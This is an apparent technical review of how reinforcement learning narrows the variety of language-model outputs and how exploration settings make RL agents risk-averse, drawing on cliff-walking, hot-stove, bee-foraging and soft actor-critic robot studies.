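When one answer has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, β determines which one the trained policy favours. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer earned a reward of 0.75 and was fairly likely under the reference policy. Another earned 1.0 but was about 6.7 times less likely. According to the formula, the trained policy should give the two answers equal probability at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. In the simulation, it favoured the first answer at β = 0.15 and the second at β =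 0.10.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the correct solution to the objective can itself lack variety. In such cases, even a model with unlimited data, perfect exploration and a perfect optimiser would lose variety. On this view, poor search doesn't explain the loss well, since optimising the objective would discard other answers even if the search found them.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, by asking it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarding both answers equally. They varied the KL weight and the random seed, and counted how often the model gave each answer during training. All but one of the standard runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the model already preferred before training.

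This result supports their practical point, but the model narrowed more than their formula predicts. When the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a model that started with a mixture should still have given both answers. Something the formula leaves out must have removed the less common answer.

Their remedy is to change the rewards. They take the good answer z that is most likely under the reference as an anchor, and give every other answer y above a quality threshold the reward

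R(z) + β [ log πref(z) − log πref(y) ]

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels πref(y), so all the good answers get the same probability. The change in reward can be tiny. In the prime-number example with β = 0.01, the reward for 17 rises from 1 to 1.022.

With these rewards, many of the runs on the 1-or-2 task ended near an even split and still used the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a chat model on open-ended prompts. With one version of the method, the model gave 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.96 with GRPO and 4.01 before training. A measure based on the meanings of the answers showed no such gain. The method relies heavily on accurate judging, because a bad answer that passes the threshold receives the same boost as a good one.

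### Does expected return itself cause the narrowing?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the missing step. They study a policy that has one adjustable score zᵢ for each outcome and turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ with a softmax. Plain gradient ascent on expected return changes each score at the rate pᵢAᵢ, where Aᵢ is the outcome's advantage. The factor pᵢ is there because training reinforces an outcome only when the model samples it. Subtracting one outcome's rate from another's gives

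d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

In the prime-number example, 13 and 17 are both correct, and both start with an advantage of 0.5. But the score for 13 rises at 0.225 per unit of time, while the score for 17 rises at only 0.025. This makes 13 more likely relative to 17, which in turn makes its updates larger still relative to those for 17. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the equation gives a ratio between their probabilities of about 800:1, up from 9:1 at the start.

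Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected return inherently causes collapse, and that entropy bonuses and KL penalties only counteract it. In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid could reach two equally rewarded outcomes, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. An agent that used all 42 paths equally would reach the first outcome 83% of the time. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus found both outcomes early in training but eventually chose the first almost every time.

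That conclusion is too broad. Every mixture of 13 and 17 has the same expected return, so the objective does not cause the drift, which comes from following the plain gradient in the scores. The natural policy gradient instead measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move. It changes each score in proportion to Aᵢ alone, so two equally good answers keep their ratio throughout training. Real training differs from both cases because network weights are shared and the optimiser rescales each update.

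A KL penalty also has a larger effect in theory than Sinha and colleagues allow. With β fixed, the equation gains a term that pulls each answer back towards the reference, and the exact dynamics have a resting point at the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, where the ratio is again 9:1. A rare answer may move back very slowly, however, because its small probability scales down the pull.

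To counter this narrowing, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the sampled group. A rare right answer then receives a larger reward than a common one, and at equilibrium each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, using a 4-billion-parameter model and a KL penalty in every condition. The share of valid solutions that appeared in samples from the trained models rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean expressions.

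Those are large gains from changing only the reward, but they don't quite isolate the cause, because the new reward favours rare answers as well as cancelling the advantage of common ones. It also makes the model keep choosing worse outcomes some of the time. If two outcomes have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the model settles on choosing them in a 2:1 ratio, for an average of 0.83, when always choosing the better one would give 1.

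Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn make a similar complaint about unequal rewards in an older forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. If "wedding" earns 1 and "party" earns 0.5, PPO keeps raising the score of "wedding" without limit. They proposed an update that stops at a softmax over the rewards, here 62% to 38%. One commenter replied that if the options were saving a life and committing murder, we would want total collapse onto the first. That seems right, since training is meant to drop worse answers. The concern is that it may also drop equally good ones, which doesn't increase the reward.

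### How entropy falls from one step to the next

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, leave the optimum aside and ask what a single update does to entropy. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each action, a small change Δz in the scores changes the entropy by

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) )

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so entropy falls when the actions whose scores rise were already likely.

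A policy that splits two actions 0.8/0.2 has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Entropy falls to 0.33 if training moves the policy to 0.9/0.1, and rises to 0.61 if training favours the less likely action and moves it to 0.7/0.3. The formula also holds for small steps. When only the likely action earns a reward of 1, the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, and their covariance with the log-probabilities is 0.22. A natural-gradient step of size 0.1 then lowers entropy by about 0.022. When only the unlikely action earns the reward, entropy rises by the same amount.

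Such a rise doesn't last if the unlikely action keeps being rewarded. Entropy peaks at 0.69 when the two actions are equally likely. After that, the originally unlikely action is the more likely one, and each further reward for it lowers entropy.

A pretrained model tends to be right more often when it is confident, so reward mostly goes to answers that were already likely. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and found that the covariance between confidence and reward stayed positive throughout, following a curve much like that of the entropy loss. The covariance was larger on easy prompts, where the model's confidence was a better guide to the right answer. In runs on 11 models with no entropy bonus or KL penalty, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They fitted a simple law relating the two.

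These runs recorded entropy during sampling without changing an exploration setting. The evidence for the formula is also weaker than two similar curves suggest. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compares the covariance with the entropy change at each step across several GRPO variants and reports generally small rank correlations. The paper suggests that the optimiser may be responsible, because the derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. The formula probably predicts the direction of the trend well but the change at any particular step poorly.

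### Which tokens raise entropy

With thousands of tokens to choose from, "already likely" needs a definition. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) give one in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* for the simplest case, where an update raises one token's score and leaves the others unchanged. The update lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e⁻ᴴ, where H is the entropy before the update, and raises entropy if the probability is below that threshold.

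For the 0.8/0.2 policy, the threshold is e⁻⁰·⁵⁰, or 0.61, so rewarding the 0.2 token raises entropy. If the remaining 0.8 is instead spread over eighty tokens at 0.01 each, entropy is 4.0 nats and the threshold falls to 0.018, so rewarding the 0.2 token lowers entropy. Whether rewarding a token raises or lowers entropy therefore depends on the rest of the distribution as well as the token's own probability.

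A GRPO update moves every score at the position, so Wang and colleagues add a correction. They define S = p(H + log p) for each token, where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy at that position, and show that the entropy change is proportional to the average S under the policy minus the sampled token's S. With two tokens at probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, rewarding the likely token lowers entropy by 0.089 times the step size, and rewarding the unlikely one raises it by 0.355 times the step size. The model samples the likely token four times as often, so the two effects would cancel exactly if both tokens earned the same advantage.

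To a first approximation, entropy falls only if the likely tokens receive more reward than the unlikely ones. Sampling likely tokens more often is not enough on its own. This is hard to reconcile with a common explanation of entropy collapse, in which the model simply reinforces whichever tokens it produces most often.

### Noise that adds up

The cancellation holds only on average and for small steps. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) consider the remaining effect in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. Suppose chance moves the 0.8/0.2 policy to 0.9/0.1 half the time and to 0.7/0.3 the other half. The average probability of the likely action is still 0.8, but the average entropy falls from 0.50 to (0.33 + 0.61)/2, or 0.47.

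Each batch is sampled from the policy that the last batch produced, so lost variety in the model's outputs isn't restored and the losses accumulate. Populations lose gene variants in a similar way through chance differences in who reproduces.

Huang and colleagues isolated the effect by training language models on their own samples with a reward of 1 for every answer. Entropy fell even though there was nothing to learn. It also fell when every answer received a reward of −1, as the theory predicts for expected entropy, although penalising likely answers most often might be expected to spread the probability out. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline from the reward, which makes the updates less noisy, slowed the loss of entropy and led to similar rewards on the training set.

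Their proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters over the range of each update. If the parameters are the scores of a two-action policy, entropy stops being concave once one action has more than about 82% of the probability. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that an already confident model must lose entropy at the next step, though such a model may well continue to narrow over a longer run.

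Huang and colleagues also separate harmless entropy loss from the kind that removes good answers. With accuracy ρ, the entropy over whole answers is

H = h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻

where h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, H⁺ is the entropy among right answers and H⁻ the entropy among wrong ones. In the prime-number example H⁺ is 0.33 and H⁻ is ln 50, or 3.9, which gives a total of 2.8 nats at 50% accuracy. If accuracy rises to 99% and the right answers stay at 9:1, the total falls to 0.42. Most of the entropy has gone, but the model is just as willing to answer 17 instead of 13 as it was before.

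Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal update, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy, multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. They attribute the narrowing among right answers partly to noise in real updates. A graph of total entropy doesn't separate this narrowing from the loss of wrong answers, so the fast early fall that Cui and colleagues recorded may come largely from wrong answers becoming less likely.

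### What changing the settings should do

The accounts are partly compatible, since some describe the optimum and others describe the path towards it. But they lead to different predictions about what happens when an engineer changes a setting.

| Account | Larger entropy bonus | Larger KL weight | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the optimum (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Evens out equally good answers and keeps more of the slightly worse ones | Keeps more of the slightly worse answers, but leaves equally good ones in the reference's ratio | Brings the policy to the optimum, where it stays |
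| Frequency weighting (Sinha and colleagues) | Opposes the narrowing | Opposes the narrowing | Narrows the model further, even among equally good answers |
| Covariance (Cui and colleagues) | Pushes entropy up against the covariance | Holds entropy nearer to the reference's | Lowers entropy quickly, then slowly as the covariance shrinks |
| Sampling noise (Huang and colleagues) | No specific prediction | Limits the drift but also the gain in reward | Accumulates more noise |

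In principle an entropy bonus has one advantage over a KL penalty, because it would bring 13 and 17 to an even split. But it treats all the other tokens the same way. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. The softmax optimum gives the good token a probability above 99.9% at α = 0.05, but only 18% at α = 0.1, because there are so many worthless tokens.

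Trained models behave in much the same way. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model trained with a plain entropy bonus. Its choice of first token became nearly uniform, and many of the top-ranked tokens were meaningless. Cui and colleagues varied the bonus coefficient and found that 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy stable, and 0.01 made it explode. Even the stable setting didn't improve accuracy over their other baselines.

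They also varied the KL penalty, which steadied entropy but made the model less accurate. Huang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. They then tried a penalty that applies only to changes in the mixture of right answers, leaving the model free to abandon wrong ones. This version reached higher accuracy than the ordinary penalty while preserving about as much variety among right answers. The comparison supports their claim that much of an ordinary KL penalty's effect is to preserve wrong answers.

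The 1-or-2 task gives some evidence on the remaining disagreement. The optimum alone would have kept a mixture of the two numbers. Without noise in the updates, frequency weighting would send every run to the number the untrained model preferred. Most of the collapsed runs went there, but apparently not all, which suggests that chance played a part. Much larger batches would help separate the effects of frequency weighting and sampling noise, because they reduce the noise without changing the weighting.

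There is no reason, under any of these accounts, to expect lost variety to return when the penalty is removed. At β = 0, a model that always answers 13 gets the same reward as one that alternates between answers, so further training on that reward would not push the model back towards variety. Frequency weighting and noise would both narrow it further.

Raising the sampling temperature is a poor substitute. For the model that reached 99% accuracy with its right answers at 800:1, sampling at τ = 2 raises the share of 17 from 0.1% to 2%, but also raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to 41%, assuming each answer is a single token. Greedy decoding doesn't reveal the change, since it returns 13 both before and after training.

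## Small simulations: caution learned from the agent's own choices

Random exploration can make an agent cautious even when its objective contains only reward. Small simulations show two ways this can happen. The agent may learn to allow for its own random moves, or it may stop trying an option after some bad luck and never learn that it was fine. More exploration strengthens the allowance for random moves but weakens the effect of bad luck.

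### Walking beside a cliff

Cliff walking is a textbook task on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move. If it moves into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The shortest route goes up one row, along the cliff edge and down again, which takes 13 moves. The route along the top row takes 17.

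Suppose the agent makes a random move with probability ε = 0.1, in one of four directions. Each step along the edge then has a 2.5% chance of sending it over, and the chance of at least one fall in ten steps is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Since the agent starts again after each fall, it averages about 0.29 falls for each trip it completes (0.22/0.78, before rounding). It loses about 29 points to these falls, more than twice what it loses for the 13 moves.

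A path one row further back is much safer. If the agent heads straight back up after slipping down a row, it falls only when two consecutive random moves go wrong. The chance of that over ten steps is about 0.6%, and the detour adds only two moves.

After each move, the algorithm shifts its estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target, and the choice of target decides whether the agent learns to take the detour:

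Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, b) over all actions b

Beside the cliff, the agent's actual next action a′ is sometimes the step over the edge, so Sarsa's estimates for the edge squares include the penalty for falling. Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action instead, which leaves out that step, so a fall lowers only the estimate for the move that caused it.

With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the edge route and keeps falling off it, while Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and earns more per episode. When ε is set to zero at test, the Q-learning agent walks the edge without falling and scores −13, while the Sarsa agent still makes its detour and scores −17 if it uses the top row. Sarsa's caution counts as a disposition because it is in the mode of its policy. Further training at ε = 0 would not remove it, because the agent no longer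 visits the edge squares and so never updates its low estimates of their value.

Lowering ε gradually during training can remove this caution. When ε is small, an agent walking along the edge loses about 250ε points per trip to falls (ten steps, each with a chance of ε/4 of losing 100), while taking the shortest detour loses it 2. The edge therefore becomes the better route once ε drops below about 0.008. According to lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone, Q-learning converges to the optimal values if it keeps visiting every state and action and its step sizes shrink suitably. For Sarsa to converge, its policy must also become greedy. Both agents end up on the edge if ε falls slowly enough to allow those visits, but Sarsa keeps the detour if ε drops from 0.1 to zero at once.

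Sarsa also tends to be more cautious than its random moves justify. It often learns to travel along the top row, as far from the cliff as the grid allows, even though that route takes two more moves than the row below and reduces the expected penalty from falls by less than a point. Noisy estimates may explain this. One fall can sharply lower the estimated value of a square, and the agent then visits that square less often, so it is slow to correct the estimate.

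### The hot stove effect

The same failure of correction can occur without a cliff or a random slip. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, proposed that learning itself may explain why people and organisations often look averse to risk, which observers tend to attribute to character or culture. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner discovers that it has overrated an option by continuing to choose it, but it stops choosing an option it underrates, so that mistake lasts.

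Suppose a safe option always pays 1 and a gamble pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The learner values the gamble at whatever it paid last time, and chooses at random with probability ε = 0.1. After a payoff of 2 it prefers the gamble, so it takes it with probability 0.95 each round and gambles again after about 1.05 rounds on average. After a payoff of 0 it takes the gamble only through a random choice, with probability 0.05 each round, so it takes 20 rounds on average to gamble again. The two payoffs are equally common, so it gambles about once every 10.5 rounds, or 9.5% of the time. For any ε, the fraction of rounds spent gambling is ε(1 − ε/2).

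This learner estimates the gamble's value at zero 95% of the time. If an engineer stops the learning at a random moment and sets ε to zero, there is a 95% chance that the finished agent will always choose the safe option. If the agent instead keeps learning without exploring, it never gambles again after the next time the gamble returns 0.

None of this lowers the learner's average reward while both options have the same average. But if the gamble gives a reward of 0 or 3, the learner makes exactly the same choices and earns about 1.05 per round, whereas always gambling would earn 1.5. Q-learning doesn't help, because its update is the same as Sarsa's in a task with no next state.

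The effect is extreme when a learner remembers only the last payoff, but it persists with a longer memory. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that averages all its payoffs and never entirely avoids an option. It observes two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it takes ten more, and otherwise only one. A first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 in expectation, because ten new payoffs dilute it, whereas a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across all learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero.

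Better reasoning only partly solves the problem. Denrell proves that learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule are right on average about such options, but that most of them still end up with an estimate below the prior mean when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed. The average is right because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates. The bias in simple averages fades as payoffs accumulate, so it matters most to learners with little experience.

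The bias in the choice itself can persist, though. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied a learner that averages all past payoffs and lowers ε towards zero slowly enough that it never stops making random choices. They proved that its probability of choosing a certain payoff of 0 over an even gamble between +1 and −1 approaches 1. Adding 1 to every payoff gives the earlier example.

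The proof follows the gamble's running total. When the total is above zero, the learner gambles nearly every round and the total changes quickly. When it is below zero, the total changes only when the learner picks the gamble at random, so it can stay there for a very long time. The learner's average for the gamble still converges to the true value, but it is nearly always slightly too low. When the options are equally good, that slight error is enough to make the learner avoid the gamble.

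If the gamble is strictly better, this learner eventually finds out, but that can be slow. In a simulation by Haupt and Narayanan, the learner preferred a certain payoff of 0 to a gamble that averaged 0.1 for a long time. They propose two corrections. One gives extra weight to payoffs from choices the learner was unlikely to make, and the other adds a bonus to the estimate of any option it has seldom tried. Under the conditions of their proofs, either correction makes the learner neutral between equally good options. The bonus is also a form of exploration, but one directed at the options the learner has neglected.

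### Simulated bees

Real bumblebees also prefer steady rewards. In one experiment, blue artificial flowers always held 2 microlitres of sugar solution, while a third of the yellow ones held 6 and the rest were empty. The averages were equal, but the bees made about 85% of their visits to blue flowers. The usual explanation is that each extra drop is worth less to the bee than the one before. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) tested whether learning could produce the preference without this assumption.

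In one simulation, a small neural network controlled each bee as it flew over a field of blue and yellow flowers. The bees that gathered the most nectar were more likely to have offspring, and mutation and recombination varied the learning rule over 500 generations. No bee inherited what its parents had learned about particular flowers. The better colour changed during each bee's life, so only bees that learned quickly did well. Five of the ten runs produced bees that learned from rewards.

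Niv and colleagues then gave 200 of these bees a choice between flowers that always held 0.5 microlitres and flowers that held 1 microlitre half the time. The bees consistently preferred the steady ones. This preference could have been left over from evolution, when the steady flower had also been the richer one. So the researchers bred new populations in fields where one colour always held 0.8 microlitres and the other always held 0.3. These bees had never encountered a variable flower, but they avoided it too.

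The evolved bees learned very fast. Their learning rate was about 0.8, so each new reward closed about 80% of the gap between the old estimate and the reward. One empty flower could cut an estimate of 0.5 to about 0.1. When Niv and colleagues fixed the learning rate at different values in bees that had already evolved, higher rates produced stronger risk aversion. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about how bees choose, any learning rate above zero leads bees choosing between a variable and a constant flower to make fewer than half their visits to the variable one. For two variable flowers, they relied on simulation.

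These experiments changed the learning rate but not an exploration setting, and the bees kept learning and choosing partly at random during the tests. The results are strong evidence for the mechanism, but they don't show that the aversion would survive in a frozen agent. Each bee inherited a way of learning and acquired the aversion afresh from the flowers it met. With Sarsa, the caution is already stored in the estimates when the test begins.

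### Later tests

In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) varied how randomly simulated learners chose between a safe and a risky option. The safe option paid 1, and the risky one paid 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, so a good learner should have preferred the risky option. Each learner had a learning rate η and a greediness b. At b = 0 it chose at random, and at high b it nearly always took the option with the higher estimated payoff. Raising either b or η made the learners avoid the risky option.

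We can work out where the preference flips. A learner that values the risky option at q chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−b(q − 1))), so it waits on average

1 + exp(−b(q − 1))

rounds before it gets a new payoff. The wait grows exponentially as q falls, so bad luck lasts much longer than good luck. With normal payoffs, the estimates that follow successive payoffs have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of η/(2 − η), which makes the average wait

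1 + exp( −b/2 + b²η / (2(2 − η)) )

The learner chooses each option half the time when η(b + 1) = 2. Above that threshold, it prefers the safe option, even though the risky one yields 50% more reward. At η = 0.8 and b = 3, it takes the risk in only 18% of rounds over the long run. Lowering b to 1 raises this to 54%, and lowering the learning rate η to 0.2 while keeping b at 3 raises it to 73%.

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier also ran experiments with 585 people and found that many individuals were too averse to risk, as the model predicts. A moderate tendency to copy the majority reduced the problem, apparently because it led people to try the risky option again.

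The bees' risk aversion also depended on their learning at the same rate from good and bad surprises. Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, let the two rates evolve separately. When agents faced several tasks, and the riskier option had the higher average reward in at least one of them, the rate for good surprises evolved to be higher on average than the rate for bad ones. This counteracts the hot stove effect. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the estimated value of the gamble on 0 or 2 settles around 1.33, above its true value of 1. The evolved agents took risks in tasks where the riskier option had the higher average reward and avoided them in the others.

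In some tasks where taking risks was advantageous, Homma and Takezawa also found that evolution favoured agents that chose more randomly, because greedy agents could get stuck on a safe option they had happened to try early.

Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, found a similar bias towards good news in most of their simulated environments. It appeared in all 100 repetitions of most of the stable tasks, but in only 36% of repetitions when both options were highly rewarding, and never when the better option changed 31 times in 160 trials. They didn't measure risk preference, so their result concerns only one ingredient of it. But the two studies weaken the claim that good learning leads to risk aversion in general, because the bees became risk-averse under one kind of learning rule, and evolution often selects another when it is available.

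### Why more exploration has opposite effects

At the cliff, the agent's random moves are the danger. With the gamble, they are the only way for an unlucky learner to get new information. The same change in ε therefore has opposite effects on caution:

| ε | Chance of a fall in ten steps along the edge | Rounds in which the learner gambles | Chance that it always plays safe once frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
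| 0.01 | 2.5% | 1% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 37.5% | 75% |

An engineer who sees a cautious agent can't tell from the caution alone whether ε was too high or too low. Both causes can be present if ε starts high and falls quickly, because Sarsa learns about the edge while it still often acts at random, then rarely returns to update what it learned. An entropy bonus can also keep an agent away from edges, though partly because it rewards having many safe moves.

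Noise doesn't always lead to caution. In another textbook task, the agent can stop and receive 0, or move to a state with many actions whose rewards each average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. Q-learning values that state by its highest estimate, which is usually high by luck, so early in training the agent goes there far too often. Trying an overrated action tends to correct its estimate, so most of this overestimation disappears.

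### A slight bias in a neural network

These examples use tables or very small networks. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) reports a hint of something similar in larger ones. It tests a learning rule with adjustable sensitivity to risk. In one task, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into water while wind pushed it in a random direction half the time. The risk-neutral agent kept some distance from the water, but not as much as it could. The differences between the routes of agents with different risk settings were even clearer with the wind switched off. So a network can keep habits learned under random disturbance after the disturbance stops, although the wind was part of the task and not an exploration setting.

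In a different task, Delétang and colleagues had agents choose between a fixed payoff and a variable one for twenty rounds. The networks had a memory, so they could learn about the payoffs as they went along. By the last round, the neutral agent appeared "slightly risk-averse", which the researchers believe was due to noisy exploration during training.

This is very weak evidence. The researchers trained only one agent for each attitude to risk, judged the bias from a plot of its choices, and never varied the exploration. The cliff example also gives less reason to suspect these agents, because they belonged to the Q-learning family, although versions that learn from several steps at once can still be affected by some of the noise. The hot stove effect offers another explanation, since even a perfect learner may abandon the variable option after a few bad rounds and still underrate it in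 round twenty. Training several neutral agents at each of several noise levels, and comparing them with the noise off, would help separate the two explanations.

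## Experiments on simulated robots and games: caution, lost precision and dithering

Massiani and colleagues trained 25 agents at each of ten entropy coefficients, then tested them with their randomness switched off. A larger bonus generally made the trained agents better at staying out of danger. It also lowered their reward, and some stopped doing the task at all.

### Caution that stays in the mode

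The first experiment used a grid small enough to solve exactly. Three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff, and every square in the right-hand column is a goal. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. A fence keeps the agent from stepping off the cliff, so it has three possible moves instead of four when it is beside the cliff. A policy's entropy there can be at most 1.10 nats, compared with 1.39 elsewhere.

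As α rises, the mode of the best policy moves away from the fence and takes longer to reach the goal. If only entropy counts, an agent that starts on the left heads for the top left corner and stays away from the goal, even though all four moves are also available at the goal. Sarsa learns a similar detour at the textbook cliff, but from falls that its own random moves cause. No agent can fall off the fenced cliff, and Massiani and colleagues computed these policies from the rules of the grid, without trial and error, so the detour there comes from the objective alone.

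Real robots can fall, so Massiani and colleagues also removed the fence and gave the agent a penalty p for stepping off. A fallen agent stays in the cliff forever, where all four moves do the same thing and it keeps collecting the full entropy bonus. No reward on this grid is above zero, so no other state can have a higher value. The value of a fatal step is therefore at most p below that of a safe one, and the softmax policy chooses it at least exp(−p/α) times as often. With p = 20, that minimum ratio is 0.7% at α = 4 and 37% at α = 20. A large enough α overcomes any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to grow with α. They proved that, for a given α, any penalty above some finite threshold gives the policy the same mode as a fence would.

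They then used soft actor-critic to train neural networks on two simulated machines, with α fixed at values from 0.1 to 1.0. They added no outside disturbance during training. In the tests, they added random noise to every action while each agent followed the mode of its policy for 100 episodes.

One machine was a pendulum that started upright and earned the most reward at a lean of 40°. Leaning to 90° ended the episode and brought a 90-point penalty. The motor is too weak to hold 40°. With the standard task's weight and gravity, its maximum torque of 2 can hold a lean of at most about 24°. Holding a 20° lean takes 1.7 of that torque and leaves 0.3 to resist a push, whereas a 10° lean leaves 1.1. All the agents leaned towards the target, but those trained with a larger α settled nearer to upright.

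The other machine was the hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and keeping a healthy posture. Losing that posture ended the episode and brought a penalty, which is 500 points in the paper's description but 300 in its list of settings. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agents avoided failure.

| α in training | Pendulum, noise up to ±1 | Pendulum, noise up to ±2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to ±0.5 | Hopper, noise up to ±1 |
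|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 0% | 92% | 35% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Noise of ±2 is as strong as the pendulum's motor, and noise of ±1 is as strong as the hopper's. The trend is clear for both machines, although the hopper's results varied a lot between training runs and the largest α was not always best.

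The sturdier agents earned less reward when nothing disturbed them. The hopper moved more slowly, and in some runs at high α it stood still and collected the reward for good posture. Standing still counts as a success in the table because the hopper doesn't fall. Massiani and colleagues call it arguably the most robust behaviour, but they also attribute it to training getting stuck in poor solutions. So some of the hopper's apparent caution may be a failure to learn to hop.

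Even so, this is good evidence for a disposition, because the researchers trained many agents at each value of an exploration setting and measured the result with exploration off. They trained no agents without a bonus, so the experiment only compares larger bonuses with smaller ones.

It also doesn't show how the networks learned to be cautious. Soft actor-critic's value estimates are calculated for an agent that keeps acting at random, much as Sarsa's are, and a larger α makes those actions noisier. The agents may have learned to allow for their own random actions as well as to prefer states with more safe moves. Falling also ends the episode, so the robot collects no more entropy bonus and loses more reward by falling as α grows. Without that extra loss, the robots might have become less safe at high α, as the agent on the unfenced grid does.

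### Tasks that need exact actions

The pendulum has a safe position with plenty of torque to spare. Zhang and colleagues studied tasks in which the agent must act precisely to succeed. In one, a vehicle has to follow a curved track at speed, and the tyre model allows it to slip. In another, the agent has to fly a quadrotor drone along a simple path by setting the speed of each rotor. In a third, the agent controls a four-legged robot with eight joints.

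In experiments with five random seeds, PPO with no entropy bonus did better than soft actor-critic with α = 0.2 on all three tasks. Soft actor-critic learned to fly a simplified quadrotor, controlling only its thrust and forward tilt, but failed when it had to control all four rotors.

It beat PPO on three other tasks, including the standard hopper. In one, an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. PPO's policy settled on moves towards the middle of the wall and became less and less random, until it had little chance of trying the way round.

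Neither algorithm is better on every task, but these results can't show that entropy caused the failures. Soft actor-critic learns from a store of up to a million past steps, while PPO learns from its latest 2,048 steps and limits each update by clipping. The two also used different learning rates on most tasks. Any of these differences could affect the results on a task with little room for error.

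The value estimates suggest that entropy is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues trained an extra network alongside soft actor-critic, on the same stored experience, to estimate future reward without future entropy. At one moment when the vehicle is about to leave the track, the estimates with entropy are high across a wide range of actions, and the action at the centre of the policy steers the vehicle further off. The estimates without entropy are high only in a small region, where the vehicle brakes and steers back, and PPO's action lies in that region. The agent's experience therefore contained enough information to find the right action. Always taking the most probable action wouldn't have helped, because the centre of the policy was wrong.

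They then changed soft actor-critic to make SAC-AdaEnt, which learns values with and without entropy and compares them on a sample of actions in each state. If the two differ too much, it updates the policy using the values without entropy. The policy still gets a bonus for being random in the current state. It loses only the credit for reaching states where it can be random later, which is the cause of the problem according to the option-counting argument. The scores below are means and standard deviations, and higher is better.

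| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, α adjusted automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor's average loss fell by almost half, and its results became much more consistent. The vehicle's average also improved, but that gain is less certain because the scores overlap so much. The same change improved soft Q-learning, another method with an entropy bonus, on both tasks. These comparisons are much better evidence about entropy than the one with PPO, because most of the algorithm stays the same. Adjusting α automatically, which changes the bonus everywhere at once, helped the vehicle but hurt the quadrotor.

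The hopper results suggest that an entropy bonus does not always make robots cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that, at one point in training, soft actor-critic made the hopper lean forward, a risky move that the values without entropy did not favour. Leaning forward led the robot to discover better ways of hopping. Massiani and colleagues had added a large penalty for falling to the same task and tested finished agents, with values of α up to five times as high as Zhang's. The bonus favours states with many options, which can be safe states or, as with the vehicle, ones where the agent has already lost control and its actions make little difference.

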